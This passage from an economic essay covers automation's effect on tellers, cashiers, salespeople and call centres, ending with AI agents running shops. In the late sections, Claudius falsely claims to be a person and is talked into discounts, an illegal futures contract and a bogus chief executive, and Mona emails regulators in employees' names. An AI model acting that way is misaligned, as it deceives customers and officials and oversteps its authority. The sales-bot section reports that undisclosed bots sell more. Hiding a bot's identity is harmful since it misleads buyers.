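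The number of bank branches started to fall later than the number of tellers. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* presented the survival of both as good news, because the US had slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007. But the number of tellers had been falling for several years by 2017, so banks must have been running their branches with fewer of them.

The evidence that mobile banking reduced teller jobs is weaker than the evidence that dial telephones reduced operator jobs. Smartphones spread across the country at about the same time, which makes it hard to compare places with and without them. People were also using less cash and writing fewer checks. And the bureau had already noted in its forecast for 2020 that some areas had plenty of banks, so branch growth might have stopped even without smartphones.

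The decline is consistent with Bessen's general argument. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) found that employment rose and fell in a similar way in the US textile, steel and car industries. Automation first increased employment because people bought much more as prices fell. Once people had about as much as they wanted, further automation reduced employment. But popular accounts of the cash machine often leave out the decline. In August 2026, Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI* still cited the growth in branches to reassure readers about AI.

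### A test for call centers and shops

Cheaper service can save jobs only if people want much more of it and the extra service still needs workers. In an article for the Japanese research institute RIETI, Bessen points out that fully automating a job necessarily reduces employment in it, while partial automation can increase employment. Employment can grow even when most of the work is automated, as it did in 19th-century weaving.

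If a machine saves a share *s* of the labor in each unit of service, and the number of units grows by a share *g*, employment is multiplied by (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*). Employment stays level when *g* = *s* / (1 − *s*), so the growth needed to maintain it increases very quickly as *s* approaches 100%.

| Work | Labor saved | Growth needed to keep jobs level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving, 19th century | 98% per yard of cloth | 50 times as much cloth | Output grew by even more, and weaving jobs increased |
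| Urban bank tellers, 1988–2004 | 35% per branch | 1.54 times as many branches | 1.43 times as many branches |
| Telephone operators in large cities | Up to 80%, by AT&T's forecast | 5 times as much work for operators | In smaller cities, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% |
| Support agents in T-Tech's test | 30.4% per customer | 1.44 times as many customers | Unknown, because the test lasted only eight days |

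Even a huge increase in local telephone calls would not have brought operators' jobs back, because an extra call no longer needed an operator. Banks, however, still needed tellers for each extra branch.

Customers also have to notice the saving. Suppose wages make up half the price of a service, automation saves 35% of the labor, and competition forces the company to pass on all of the saving. The price then falls by 17.5%, and this cut has to increase sales by 54% to keep employment from falling. If the company keeps some of the saving, as the telephone companies did, the price falls by less.

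Employment in call centers therefore depends on whether cheaper support leads to enough additional contacts that only a human can handle. Callers usually don't pay for support, so companies can't attract more calls by cutting its price. They could use the savings to shorten waiting times or offer phone support to customers who previously had only email, and some people who now give up would then get through. But people mostly contact their bank or phone company when they have a problem, which limits the extra demand. Any additional questions that software answers also create no work for support agents.

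In shops, cheaper checkouts could offset the loss of cashier jobs if they led people to buy much more, or chains to open many more staffed stores. Checkout wages are a small part of the price of groceries, so even free checkouts would not make food much cheaper. The offsetting jobs would have to come mostly from new stores, as they came from new branches in banking.

The comparison with tellers could also fail because a bank branch has to be staffed and near its customers, while a call center does not. A company can serve twice as many customers without opening new local offices, and it can send the work that still needs humans to another country.

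It could also fail if software takes over the tasks that were supposed to remain human. Bessen's 2015 argument relied partly on salespeople's ability to understand what customers need and reassure them, which he wrote that computer scientists did not expect computers to do anytime soon. Software can now do a good part of this. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, thinks AI is still closer to the cash machine phase than to the mobile banking phase. That is plausible where software handles only simple questions, but much less so where it solves the whole problem or removes the reason to call.

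Young women who would once have become telephone operators found other work largely because offices and restaurants were hiring. Language models can do much of the typing, note-taking and filing that many of them were hired to do, so people who can't find work in call centers today may have fewer similar jobs to turn to.

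## Self-checkout and cashierless stores

Supermarkets automated part of the cashier's job by having customers do it themselves, much as telephone companies had done with the operator's job. Amazon went further and opened stores where nobody scans anything. Both systems save labor largely by removing the little conversation that buying groceries required, rather than by simulating a salesperson.

### How the systems work

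At an ordinary self-checkout, the shopper scans each barcode, selects loose fruit and vegetables from a list on a screen, and pays. Some machines also weigh the items in the bagging area. If the weight does not match the scanned items, the machine stops and alerts an employee. In "scan and go" systems, the shopper scans items with a handheld scanner or a phone while shopping, and an employee may check some of them before the shopper leaves.

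*Self Checkout*, a guide from the industry research group ECR Retail Loss, dates self-checkouts to the late 1980s or early 1990s. Retailers first bought them mainly to save labor. As some customers came to prefer them, stores also began offering them as a convenience.

Amazon's Just Walk Out system removes the need to scan products. Shoppers identify themselves at the entrance with an app or a payment card. Cameras track them and the products they pick up, while shelf sensors register changes in weight. Software combines the camera and sensor data to work out who took what, and charges each shopper after they leave. This is much harder than reading a barcode, because two people may reach for the same shelf or someone may put a product back in the wrong place.

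### How much of the work moved to customers

About a third of US grocery transactions go through self-checkout and about 60% through staffed lanes, according to FMI (2026), a trade association of food retailers. The self-checkout share almost doubled between 2018 and 2021, when it reached 30% in an earlier FMI survey reported by Fortune (2023). It has barely grown since. In the earlier survey, 96% of retailers already offered self-checkout, so few were left to adopt it.

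Other estimates are higher. The University of Leicester reported that Matt Hopkins, a criminologist, studied 39 large retailers from 11 countries in 2026 and found that 54% of transactions went through self-checkout, but that figure covers only stores that have the machines. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-checkout a Failed Experiment* cites an estimate of 55% for grocery stores in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with FMI's 30% a year earlier unless the two cover very different stores.

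A third of transactions is probably much less than a third of the work, because shoppers with full carts tend to prefer a cashier. If the average purchase at a machine has a third as many items as one at a staffed lane, the machines handle a third of the transactions but only a seventh of the items.

### Theft and honest mistakes

In 2018 Adrian Beck, also of the University of Leicester, published the first large estimate of how much self-checkout adds to "shrink", the stock retailers lose to theft, error and other causes. His rule of thumb was that each percentage point of transactions at self-checkout costs a store another 0.01% of its sales. Grocers typically lost about 0.67% of sales, according to Fuels Market News' *New report reveals the extent of losses from self-checkout*. By that rule, a store with half its transactions at self-checkout would lose about three-quarters more than usual.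 In another of Beck's data sets, losses were only 31% higher in stores where 55–60% of transactions went through the machines.

Hopkins's newer estimates are closer to the lower figure. The Grocer reported that losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after stores introduced self-checkout, and that stores with the machines lost 33% more than stores without them. The 33% figure is weaker evidence because retailers choose where to install the machines. If they favor large, busy stores, those stores might have lost more anyway. The 22% figure avoids some of this problem, but it could still reflect other changes that year, such as a general rise in shoplifting.

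The most common problem was an unscanned item, which occurred in 1% to 4.8% of transactions and cost the store an average of €2.50. Choosing the wrong product on the screen was rarer and cost €1.50. Walkaways, in which a customer leaves without paying for anything, were much rarer still but cost €88 each.

Retailers' estimates of how much of these losses is theft ranged from 6% to 80%, which suggests that they are mostly guessing. When a screen asked shoppers to check or rescan an item, they corrected the mistake more than 80% of the time. That doesn't prove they were honest, since a thief who realizes the store is watching would also correct it. In a survey by The Grocer, almost 40% of UK shoppers admitted failing to scan at least one item.

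How much loss retailers find also depends on how thoroughly they check. Beck's study included 140 million scan-and-go transactions. When employees checked only some of a shopper's items, they found an error in 2.9% of purchases. When they rescanned every item in 20,000 randomly chosen purchases, they found an error in 43.4%. Shoppers with 50 items had a 60% chance of making at least one mistake, equivalent to a mistake on just under 2% of items.

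The starkest comparison of losses at self-checkout and staffed lanes comes from Grabango, which sold checkout-free technology and so had an interest in making self-checkout look bad. It used cameras to compare what shoppers picked up with what they paid for in nearly 5,000 transactions. Stores lost 3.5% of sales at self-checkout and 0.21% at staffed lanes, according to Kiosk Marketplace. Differences in how customers chose their lane could explain part of this 16-fold gap, but probably not most of it.

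Despite these losses, the machines can pay for themselves. The median US cashier earns $15.81 an hour, or about 26 cents a minute. At Hopkins's rates, unscanned items cost the store roughly 3 to 14 US cents per transaction. A machine that saves one minute of a cashier's time per transaction therefore saves more in wages than the store loses on unscanned items. But if one transaction in 1,000 were a walkaway, the average loss per transaction would rise by 10 cents, and the store also has to pay for the machines and someone to supervise them. Small differences in theft or staffing could determine whether self-checkout is profitable in a particular store.

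Retailers seem to be getting better at controlling losses from self-checkout. One retailer had 28% fewer walkaways after it installed exit gates, and monitors that show shoppers their own image reduced losses by 12%. Convenience Store, a trade magazine, reported that retailers' total losses were no higher in 2026 than in 2018, but The Grocer reported that losses from self-checkout had risen as a share of store sales over the same period. Both can be true if self-checkout use grew while other losses fell.

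### Why some chains cut back

Walmart and Target have pulled back slightly from self-checkout. Walmart removed it from a handful of stores, and Target limits how many items customers can take to the machines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Self-checkout solutions offer convenience and efficiency*. The chamber, which represents businesses, says the industry is determined to make the machines work, and FMI's figures show no decline in their use.

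Self-checkout caused problems besides theft. Customers complained about confusing error messages and doing the store's work without a discount. Employees had to monitor the machines and the shoppers at the same time. In a survey of more than 6,000 retail workers in America, Australia and Europe, 59% said self-checkout supervisors usually worked alone. The largest group, 38%, said a supervisor was responsible for seven or more machines, while 84% thought six should be the limit, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *ECR Retail Loss report offers insights into realities of managing self-checkout* (2022).

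A store that cuts supervisors to save wages gets more theft and longer waits for help. Anti-theft systems add to the problem because they raise many false alarms, and an employee has to respond to each one. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* argues that cutting staff would not necessarily be a problem if the machines reliably did the cashiers' work, but explains that in practice the remaining workers have to fix the machines and calm angry customers. The same thing can happen in a call center that cuts staff before its software can handle the calls.

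### The missing study of cashier jobs

Nobody seems to have produced a good causal estimate of how many jobs or hours self-checkout eliminated in US stores, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for the dial telephone. Researchers would need to know when each store installed its machines and how many hours its employees worked before and after, and chains rarely publish this information.

The closest evidence comes from a large Korean retailer that installed self-service checkouts in only some of its stores. Afterwards, those stores had fewer cashiers at staffed counters than the others, and the cashiers handled fewer but larger purchases. The cashiers' total workload fell by more than their number, so each cashier did less work. This suggests that the machines reduce the need for cashiers, but it doesn't show whether the retailer dismissed them, left vacancies unfilled or moved them to other tasks.

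Andrews's *The End of the (Checkout) Line* combined US employment data with interviews of store managers and union officials. It found a mixed effect on cashiers' skills, because they did less scanning and more supervising. Its method cannot separate the effect of self-checkout from that of other changes in supermarkets.

*Pseudo-Automation* (2024) describes self-checkout as a "so-so technology", a term the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use for technology that reduces the demand for workers without making production much more efficient or customers much better off. The term fits the checkout itself quite well, since customers scan more slowly than trained cashiers. Across retail as a whole, output per hour rose 5.8% in 2024 and 2.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Retail Trade*, but these figures include online retailers and don't count customers' unpaid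 time as hours worked.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon showed its first Just Walk Out store, Amazon Go, in Seattle in late 2016 and opened it to the public in 2018. The store sold convenience foods such as milk, chips and ready-to-eat meals. Fortune's *Amazon tears down Go in brick and mortar reset* (2026) describes Amazon's goal as reinventing shopping. In 2020 Amazon opened the first of its larger Amazon Fresh supermarkets, and it later added Just Walk Out to many of them.

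*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that Amazon withdrew Just Walk Out from most Fresh stores in 2024 and offered smart shopping carts instead. The carts record what the shopper puts in them. This is easier than tracking everyone in the store, because the software doesn't have to work out who is buying each item.

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its remaining 15 Go stores and 57 Fresh stores. It said that it had not created a distinctive enough experience "with the right economic model" for large-scale expansion, according to The Washington Times (2026). The closures are weaker evidence against cashierless technology than they may seem, since most Fresh stores had already stopped using it. A supermarket can also fail because of its prices, locations or products even if its checkout works.

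Amazon still licenses Just Walk Out to outside customers, including hospitals. When Amazon announced the store closures, the system was operating in more than 360 third-party locations in five countries, five times the number of stores Amazon was closing. More than 40 of Amazon's own North American warehouses also used it in their break rooms, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Amazon to close Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh* (2026).

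A likely reason for this pattern is that the cameras and sensors have to cover every shelf, so they cost more in a bigger store. A break room has few products, and its customers have little time, so saving them a few minutes in line may be worth more than in a supermarket where shoppers spend half an hour choosing groceries.

Amazon has meanwhile put more effort into grocery delivery, which also lets customers avoid the checkout line. Its same-day delivery of fresh food reached about 2,300 US cities and towns, and sales grew 40-fold from January 2025, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Amazon to close Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh physical stores*. The growth started from a small base.

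### Cashiers and retail salespersons since 2000

Frey and Osborne rated both jobs as more than 90% likely to be automatable, but employment in them has fallen only moderately since 2015. The table uses employer survey data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and its earlier editions for 2000, 2002, 2008, 2015 and 2020. The survey leaves out the self-employed.

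| Year | Cashiers, millions | Retail salespersons, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.34 | – |
| 2002 | – | 3.89 |
| 2008 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 2015 | 3.48 | 4.61 |
| 2020 | – | 3.66 |
| 2025 | 3.09 | 3.90 |

The US had 7% fewer cashiers in 2025 than in 2000, and almost exactly as many retail salespersons as in 2002. Both numbers had risen in between before falling again. From 2015 to 2025, the number of cashiers fell by 11% and the number of salespersons by 15%. Total employment grew, so their shares of all employees fell faster, from 2.5% to 2.0% for cashiers and from 3.3% to 2.5% for salespersons.

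The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of cashiers to fall by another 200,600, or 6.5%, between 2025 and 2035, the largest decline in absolute numbers in its *Occupations with the largest job declines*. That would still leave 2.9 million cashiers, and employers would need to fill about 521,300 openings a year as people leave the job. The bureau expects the number of retail salespersons to fall by only 14,000, or 0.3%. Both forecasts use a slightly broader count than the table, with 3.11 million cashiers and 4.00 million salespersons in 2025.

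The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast for cashiers implies that their decline will slow to about 0.7% a year, from 1.2% a year over the previous decade. The bureau has a poor record of forecasting this occupation, and has sometimes predicted too few jobs rather than too many. In its 1988 forecast, it expected 2.6 million cashiers in 2000, but there were 3.3 million, according to its *When the future becomes the past* (2003). The occupation added more jobs over those years than any other large occupation the bureau checked.

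### Online shopping, self-service and AI

Self-checkout was probably not the main cause of the decline in both occupations since 2015. It mainly threatens cashiers, yet they lost a smaller share of their jobs than salespersons did. Online shopping is a better explanation because it threatens both occupations by removing the visit to the store. Its share of retail sales kept growing, and the bureau gives it as the reason for lower demand for salespersons.

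This comparison is imperfect because cashiers and salespersons work in different kinds of stores. About half of cashiers work in food stores and gas stations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*. People buy gasoline in person, and groceries moved online later than clothes and electronics. Salespersons are more common in clothing, sporting goods and department stores, which faced online competition sooner. Cashiers may therefore have lost less work to online shopping than salespersons did, while losing some to self-checkout.

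That protection is disappearing. Online orders accounted for close to 75% of the growth in US grocery sales in 2025, while sales in stores stayed roughly level, according to Blue Book Services' *FMI report projects continued online grocery growth* (2026). The bureau attributes its forecast of fewer cashiers to both self-checkout and online sales, but does not say how much each contributes.

The pandemic also distorts the trend. The lowest count of salespersons in the table is from May 2020, when many shops had closed, and the number has since risen by 7%. Some customers who started shopping online that year presumably never went back to stores, so even in a careful study it would be hard to separate the effects of the pandemic from those of online shopping.

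AI has probably had little to do with the decline so far. The number of salespersons rose between 2020 and 2025, while language models were becoming good enough to serve customers. Shops reopening after the pandemic could have hidden some losses, though. Just Walk Out depends on AI, but it has only about 360 third-party locations across five countries, and the US alone has more than a million retail establishments. AI may have a larger indirect effect by detecting unscanned items, which makes self-checkout cheaper to run with few employees.

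The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI and automation to contribute to job losses in sales over the next decade, as Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reported. But in *Retail Sales Workers*, the bureau expects stores to keep needing retail salespersons, because they do many different things for customers and many people will still visit stores. For example, a salesperson can help a customer find running shoes that fit, which a self-checkout can't do.

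### Work that moved to warehouses and delivery

In a traditional store, customers find products and take them home themselves. When they order online, someone else has to find, pack and deliver the products. Online retail therefore partly reverses self-service by moving some of the work that customers did unpaid back to paid employees.

The number of people who stock shelves and fill orders rose from 1.9 million in 2015 to 2.8 million in 2025. The number who move freight and stock by hand rose from 2.5 million to 3.0 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026). Together, these two occupations gained about 1.4 million jobs, while cashiers and retail salespersons lost 1.1 million.

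Online shopping accounts for only part of the gain. Many freight workers serve factories and wholesalers, and retailers employ about 1.8 million of the stock workers, many of whom fill shelves for in-store shoppers. Others collect online orders in supermarkets, so the work has moved from the checkout to the aisles.

People who lost the old jobs also can't necessarily take the new ones. A warehouse may be a long drive from the clothing store that closed, and some cashiers can't lift heavy boxes all day. The employer survey excludes the self-employed, so it misses many of the drivers who deliver groceries for app companies.

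## Software that sells: calling bots, livestream avatars and AI shopkeepers

Unlike self-checkout, which removed most of the conversation from buying groceries, a simulated salesperson is software that talks with the customer. Kurzweil expected most transactions to involve one by 2019. Researchers have tested such software on the telephone and in online shops, and one startup has put AI agents in charge of whole businesses. The software's performance depends heavily on whether it replaces an expert salesperson, a beginner or nobody.

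### Sales calls by bots

By 2019 bots could match good telephone salespeople, at least on simple calls to customers who did not know they were talking to a bot. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) worked with a financial services company to randomly assign its customers a sales call from a bot or a human worker. Some bots disclosed that they were bots at the start of the call, while others did so later or never, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the paper's publisher, INFORMS.

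The published version, *Machines vs. Humans*, covers more than 6,200 customers. Bots that never said they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

Together, these figures imply that disclosure made the bot slightly worse at selling than an inexperienced worker. For every 100 sales by an undisclosed bot, an inexperienced worker would make 25 from the same number of calls, and a disclosed bot would make about 20.

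The calls were highly structured, which suited the software of the time. A tight script also leaves an expert little room to outperform a machine, so the result is weaker evidence about sales that require negotiation or advice. Purchases are also a narrow measure of quality, because a customer who is wrong about who is calling may buy something and regret it.

Customers considered the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed that it was a bot, even though the software was the same. Luo and colleagues concluded that the drop came from customers' subjective view of machines, not from the bot's incompetence. The drop was smaller when the bot identified itself later, and among customers who had used AI before.

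### Software for the first part of the call

Nan Jia, Xueming Luo and colleagues later tested splitting telemarketing calls between a bot and a human salesperson, in a study published in 2024. The bot handled the scripted opening, known as lead generation, to find out whether the customer might be interested. The human then did the persuading. The experiment randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers at a large call center, according to Temple University's Translational Research Center (2025).

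With the bot's help, the 40 credit card salespeople answered 2.33 times as many questions outside their script and almost doubled the share of customers who took a card, according to Temple University's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*. Jia and colleagues attribute the higher sales to more creative answers, which the salespeople could give because they no longer spent their energy on repetitive openings.

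The gains went mostly to skilled salespeople. In follow-up interviews, they described using the harder conversations to write new sales scripts, and their morale rose. Beginners felt overwhelmed. With only 40 salespeople, the comparison between skill levels rests on few individuals, but the explanation is plausible because a bot that filters out uninterested customers leaves beginners with one difficult conversation after another.

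Both telephone experiments give employers reasons to hire fewer beginners. In the first, a bot made four times as many sales as beginners did when customers weren't told it was a bot. In the second, beginners benefited least from working with a bot. New salespeople may also learn to talk to customers by delivering the scripted opening of a call, so a company that automates it might need another way to train them.

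### Chatbots that answer questions before a purchase

Online shoppers often have questions before they buy, such as whether a charger fits their phone, but nobody to ask. Answering these questions with AI is a modest form of selling, but the evidence on it is better than for most other uses of AI in sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments at a large online retail platform that sells to more than 100 countries.

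One experiment covered 44,614 shoppers who asked for help before buying in September and October 2023. The platform randomly assigned two-thirds of them to a chatbot built on a language model. The rest received an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. This was the platform's normal practice, because it reserved its limited staff for problems after a purchase.

The chatbot increased sales by 16.3%, or 27 cents per shopper. The share of shoppers who bought anything rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, while average spending among buyers did not change significantly. The chatbot therefore seems to have raised sales by helping undecided shoppers complete a purchase.

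No service is a weak baseline, and shoppers who asked for help and were refused may have left in annoyance. Fang and colleagues therefore also compare the chatbot with human staff, and find that it performed about as well on its own. When the chatbot passed difficult questions to a human, sales were 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with humans alone. The 11.5% figure is less certain than the other results, because a gap that large would arise by chance up to one time in ten even if the two arrangements were equally good.

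A chatbot could also raise sales by making things up. If it did so often, customers would presumably return more products and leave worse reviews. Return rates over the following year did not rise and ratings did not fall, which suggests that it was not a frequent problem. However, some people keep a disappointing purchase because returning it is too much trouble, especially when it came from abroad. The platform also did not share the chats, so outsiders cannot check how many answers were true, or whether the chatbot informed shoppers or pressured them.

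The platform had a stake in the results, and one author worked there while two others consulted for it during the project. However, they also published unimpressive results. Advertising titles written by a language model reduced sales by 4.5%, although the drop was not statistically significant, and personalized phone notifications had no clear effect on sales. Better product descriptions and better translation of search queries raised sales by only 2% to 3%.

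The main experiment did not replace any salespeople, because nobody had been answering these shoppers before. The comparison with human staff is more worrying for workers, because it suggests that a company that employs people to answer such questions could switch to software and lose few sales. The best results came from keeping some humans for the hard questions, but the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so a repeat of the experiment might find less need for human staff.

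### Avatars on Chinese livestreams

In Chinese livestream shopping, a host presents products on live video while viewers type questions and buy without leaving the broadcast. Some sellers now use an AI avatar as the host. To make one, a company records a person talking and gesturing, then trains software to reproduce the face, voice and movements. A language model or staff members write a sales script from the product information. Speech software reads the script aloud, and animation software matches the avatar's lips to the sound.

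Unlike a recorded advertisement, a livestream avatar can reply to viewers. The software picks out questions from the comments, such as whether a jacket comes in a larger size, and a language model writes an answer, which the avatar speaks before returning to the script. Cheaper systems look for keywords and play a prepared answer, and they have the same weaknesses as scripted chatbots.

People still do much of the work behind the broadcast. They choose the products, negotiate discounts, check the script, and watch for wrong answers about prices or stock. If a viewer doubts the stitching on a jacket, the avatar cannot pull at a seam to show it unless someone has already filmed that.

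These avatars are probably the closest thing on the market to Kurzweil's simulated person, because they have a realistic face and voice and exist to sell. But one avatar talks to a whole audience at once, so most viewers watch a sales pitch without having a conversation.

An avatar can be profitable even if it sells much less per hour than a human. In a hypothetical case, a host sells $1,000 of goods an hour for six hours a day, and an avatar sells $200 an hour for the other 18. The avatar adds $3,600 in daily sales to the host's $6,000 without replacing anyone. Some of the avatar's buyers would otherwise have bought from the host, so the true gain would be smaller. The seller could also decide that the avatar is good enough to replace the host.

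Comparisons between avatars and human hosts can easily be unfair. A famous host's avatar benefits from the audience the host built, and a heavily advertised first broadcast attracts curious viewers who may not come back. Sellers may also save their best discounts for particular broadcasts. A good test would randomly assign hours on the same channel to the avatar or the host, with the same products and prices, and count product returns as well as sales.

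### Should the software identify itself?

If disclosure cuts sales by four-fifths, as it did in the 2019 call experiment, companies have a strong incentive to hide their bots, and those that disclose will lose business to those that don't. The usual argument for disclosure is that customers are entitled to know whether they are dealing with a person or a program, and may reasonably trust one more than the other. A program, for example, can make thousands of calls at once and has no reputation of its own to protect.

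Luo and colleagues saw customers' aversion to bots as an unfounded perception that harms a competent seller, and suggested disclosing the bot late. Late disclosure preserves more sales, but partly because customers get the information when it is less useful to them. A customer who learns about the bot only after agreeing to buy has to back out of a deal instead of deciding whether to start one.

The aversion may have faded since, because disclosure had a weaker effect on customers with experience of AI, and far more people have such experience now than in 2019. But the researchers could not randomly assign past experience. Customers who had used AI may also have been younger or more comfortable with technology in general. If so, wider use would not necessarily change how everyone else reacts.

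The 79.7% figure also comes from a setting that is especially bad for a bot. The company called people who had not asked to talk, and most people would feel less rude hanging up on a machine. Someone who opens a chat window to ask about a charger wants an answer and may not care who writes it. The platform's chatbot did about as well as human staff, which fits this view, but Fang and colleagues did not vary what shoppers knew about it. I expect disclosure would reduce sales by far less than 80% in an online shop today, though it is hard to say how much less without a direct test.

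Several governments now require companies to disclose their bots in some cases. A California law in force since July 2019 forbids using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law. The law applies only where there is intent to mislead, so shops do not have to label every chatbot.

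The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026, it has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people to design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. People must be told by the first interaction at the latest, so sellers cannot delay disclosure as a sales tactic. The exception might cover a cartoon robot in a chat window, but it would not cover a lifelike voice on the telephone.

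American rules on telephone calls depend more on consent than on disclosure. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telemarketing, so a company generally needs a customer's consent before using one in a sales call. The consent requirement limits mass calling more than a disclosure rule would, since customers who consent are probably also the most willing to listen.

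China has required labels on AI-generated content, including synthetic faces and voices, since September 2025. The rule applies to livestream avatars, but a small label in the corner of a video is much easier to miss than a bot announcing itself at the start of a call. A company can therefore comply with a labeling rule and still leave many customers unaware that they are dealing with AI. How much disclosure reduces sales probably depends a great deal on how noticeable it is.

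### Claude runs a shop in an office

Besides talking to customers, a shopkeeper has to decide what to stock and how much to charge, and notice when a product loses money. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tested whether a model could do all this. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, a startup that evaluates AI by having it run businesses.

The shop was a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a tablet for self-checkout. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder, and answered customers through the office's messaging system. Employees of Andon Labs filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

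Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused to sell harmful items, but it lost money. It gave discount codes to customers who asked, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. It announced an end to the codes, then brought them back within days. When staff started ordering cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal, it quoted prices without checking the cost and sold the cubes at a loss. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

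Other failures came from invented facts. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Over one night and the following morning, it claimed to be a person, though nobody at Anthropic had instructed it to pretend, and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This kind of error could cause a company to break a disclosure rule even if it intends to be open about its software.

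Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and went much better. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Two of the most useful changes were mundane. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Balaji and colleagues similarly found that a model did better at customer support when a program controlled the order of the steps.

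Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, to impose discipline and approve financial decisions. It granted about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Because the executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model, they shared many blind spots. A business that uses one AI agent to check another may get less protection than it expects.

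The system remained easy to manipulate. One employee nearly got it to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a colleague had won a vote, and Claudius announced that colleague as the real chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters testing a vending machine talked its software into giving away the entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

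Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training models to be helpful. An assistant is often right to agree with its user, but a shop's users are customers who want lower prices. Human salespeople also give unwise discounts, but they would not repeatedly give away all their stock.

Even in the profitable weeks, the software depended on people who, for free, delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued it from awkward situations with customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), written before much of the second phase, states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

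### A boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from office refrigerators to businesses open to the public. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told an AI agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a store for less than $100,000 and make a profit. The founders did not expect the store to make much money, according to SFist (2026). Luna got the store ready for its opening day in April but scheduled no staff to work that day.

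Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna hires workers, chooses products, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. The store has stocked games and tote bags, and Luna ordered too many candles. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) also reports that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* was on sale.

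After 13 days, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a text on the shop's website, that revenue was growing and that the shop had agreements with local artists and a new book club, but that novelty would bring people in only once. By September the shop's money had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. At that rate, the remaining money would last less than eight months, with about two years left on the lease.

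The SFGate reporter also tried to buy a soda called Olipop. The clerk was not allowed to sell it, so the reporter had to order by telephone from Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. After a correction, the sale went through. Luna was almost exactly what Kurzweil meant by a simulated salesperson, but it was slower than the clerk standing nearby or an ordinary self-checkout.

Luna also needed human help to manage its staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Humans reviewed and carried out the decision, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store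 and the AI had a checklist, though he also considered Luna a decent manager who was flexible about time off.

The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent also advertised for baristas, screened their applications and interviewed them by phone. These tasks are substantial parts of a manager's job, and software would have struggled with them a few years earlier.

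Mona handled purchasing badly. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. An employee of Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text the model could consider at once, because Mona had no record of an old order after it dropped out of that text. If this is right, an ordinary inventory list would prevent many of the mistakes, much as better records helped Claudius.

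Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Willison objected that the experiment took up the time of suppliers and police, who had not agreed to take part. Mona emailed city regulators in the names of two employees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Rules written to protect buyers may not cover the officials and suppliers who deal with an AI-run business.

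The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. By May, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, although PBS reported that much of the spending was on setup. By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). The first two weeks brought in about $330 a day, so sales have fallen unless the average purchase is now more than $33.

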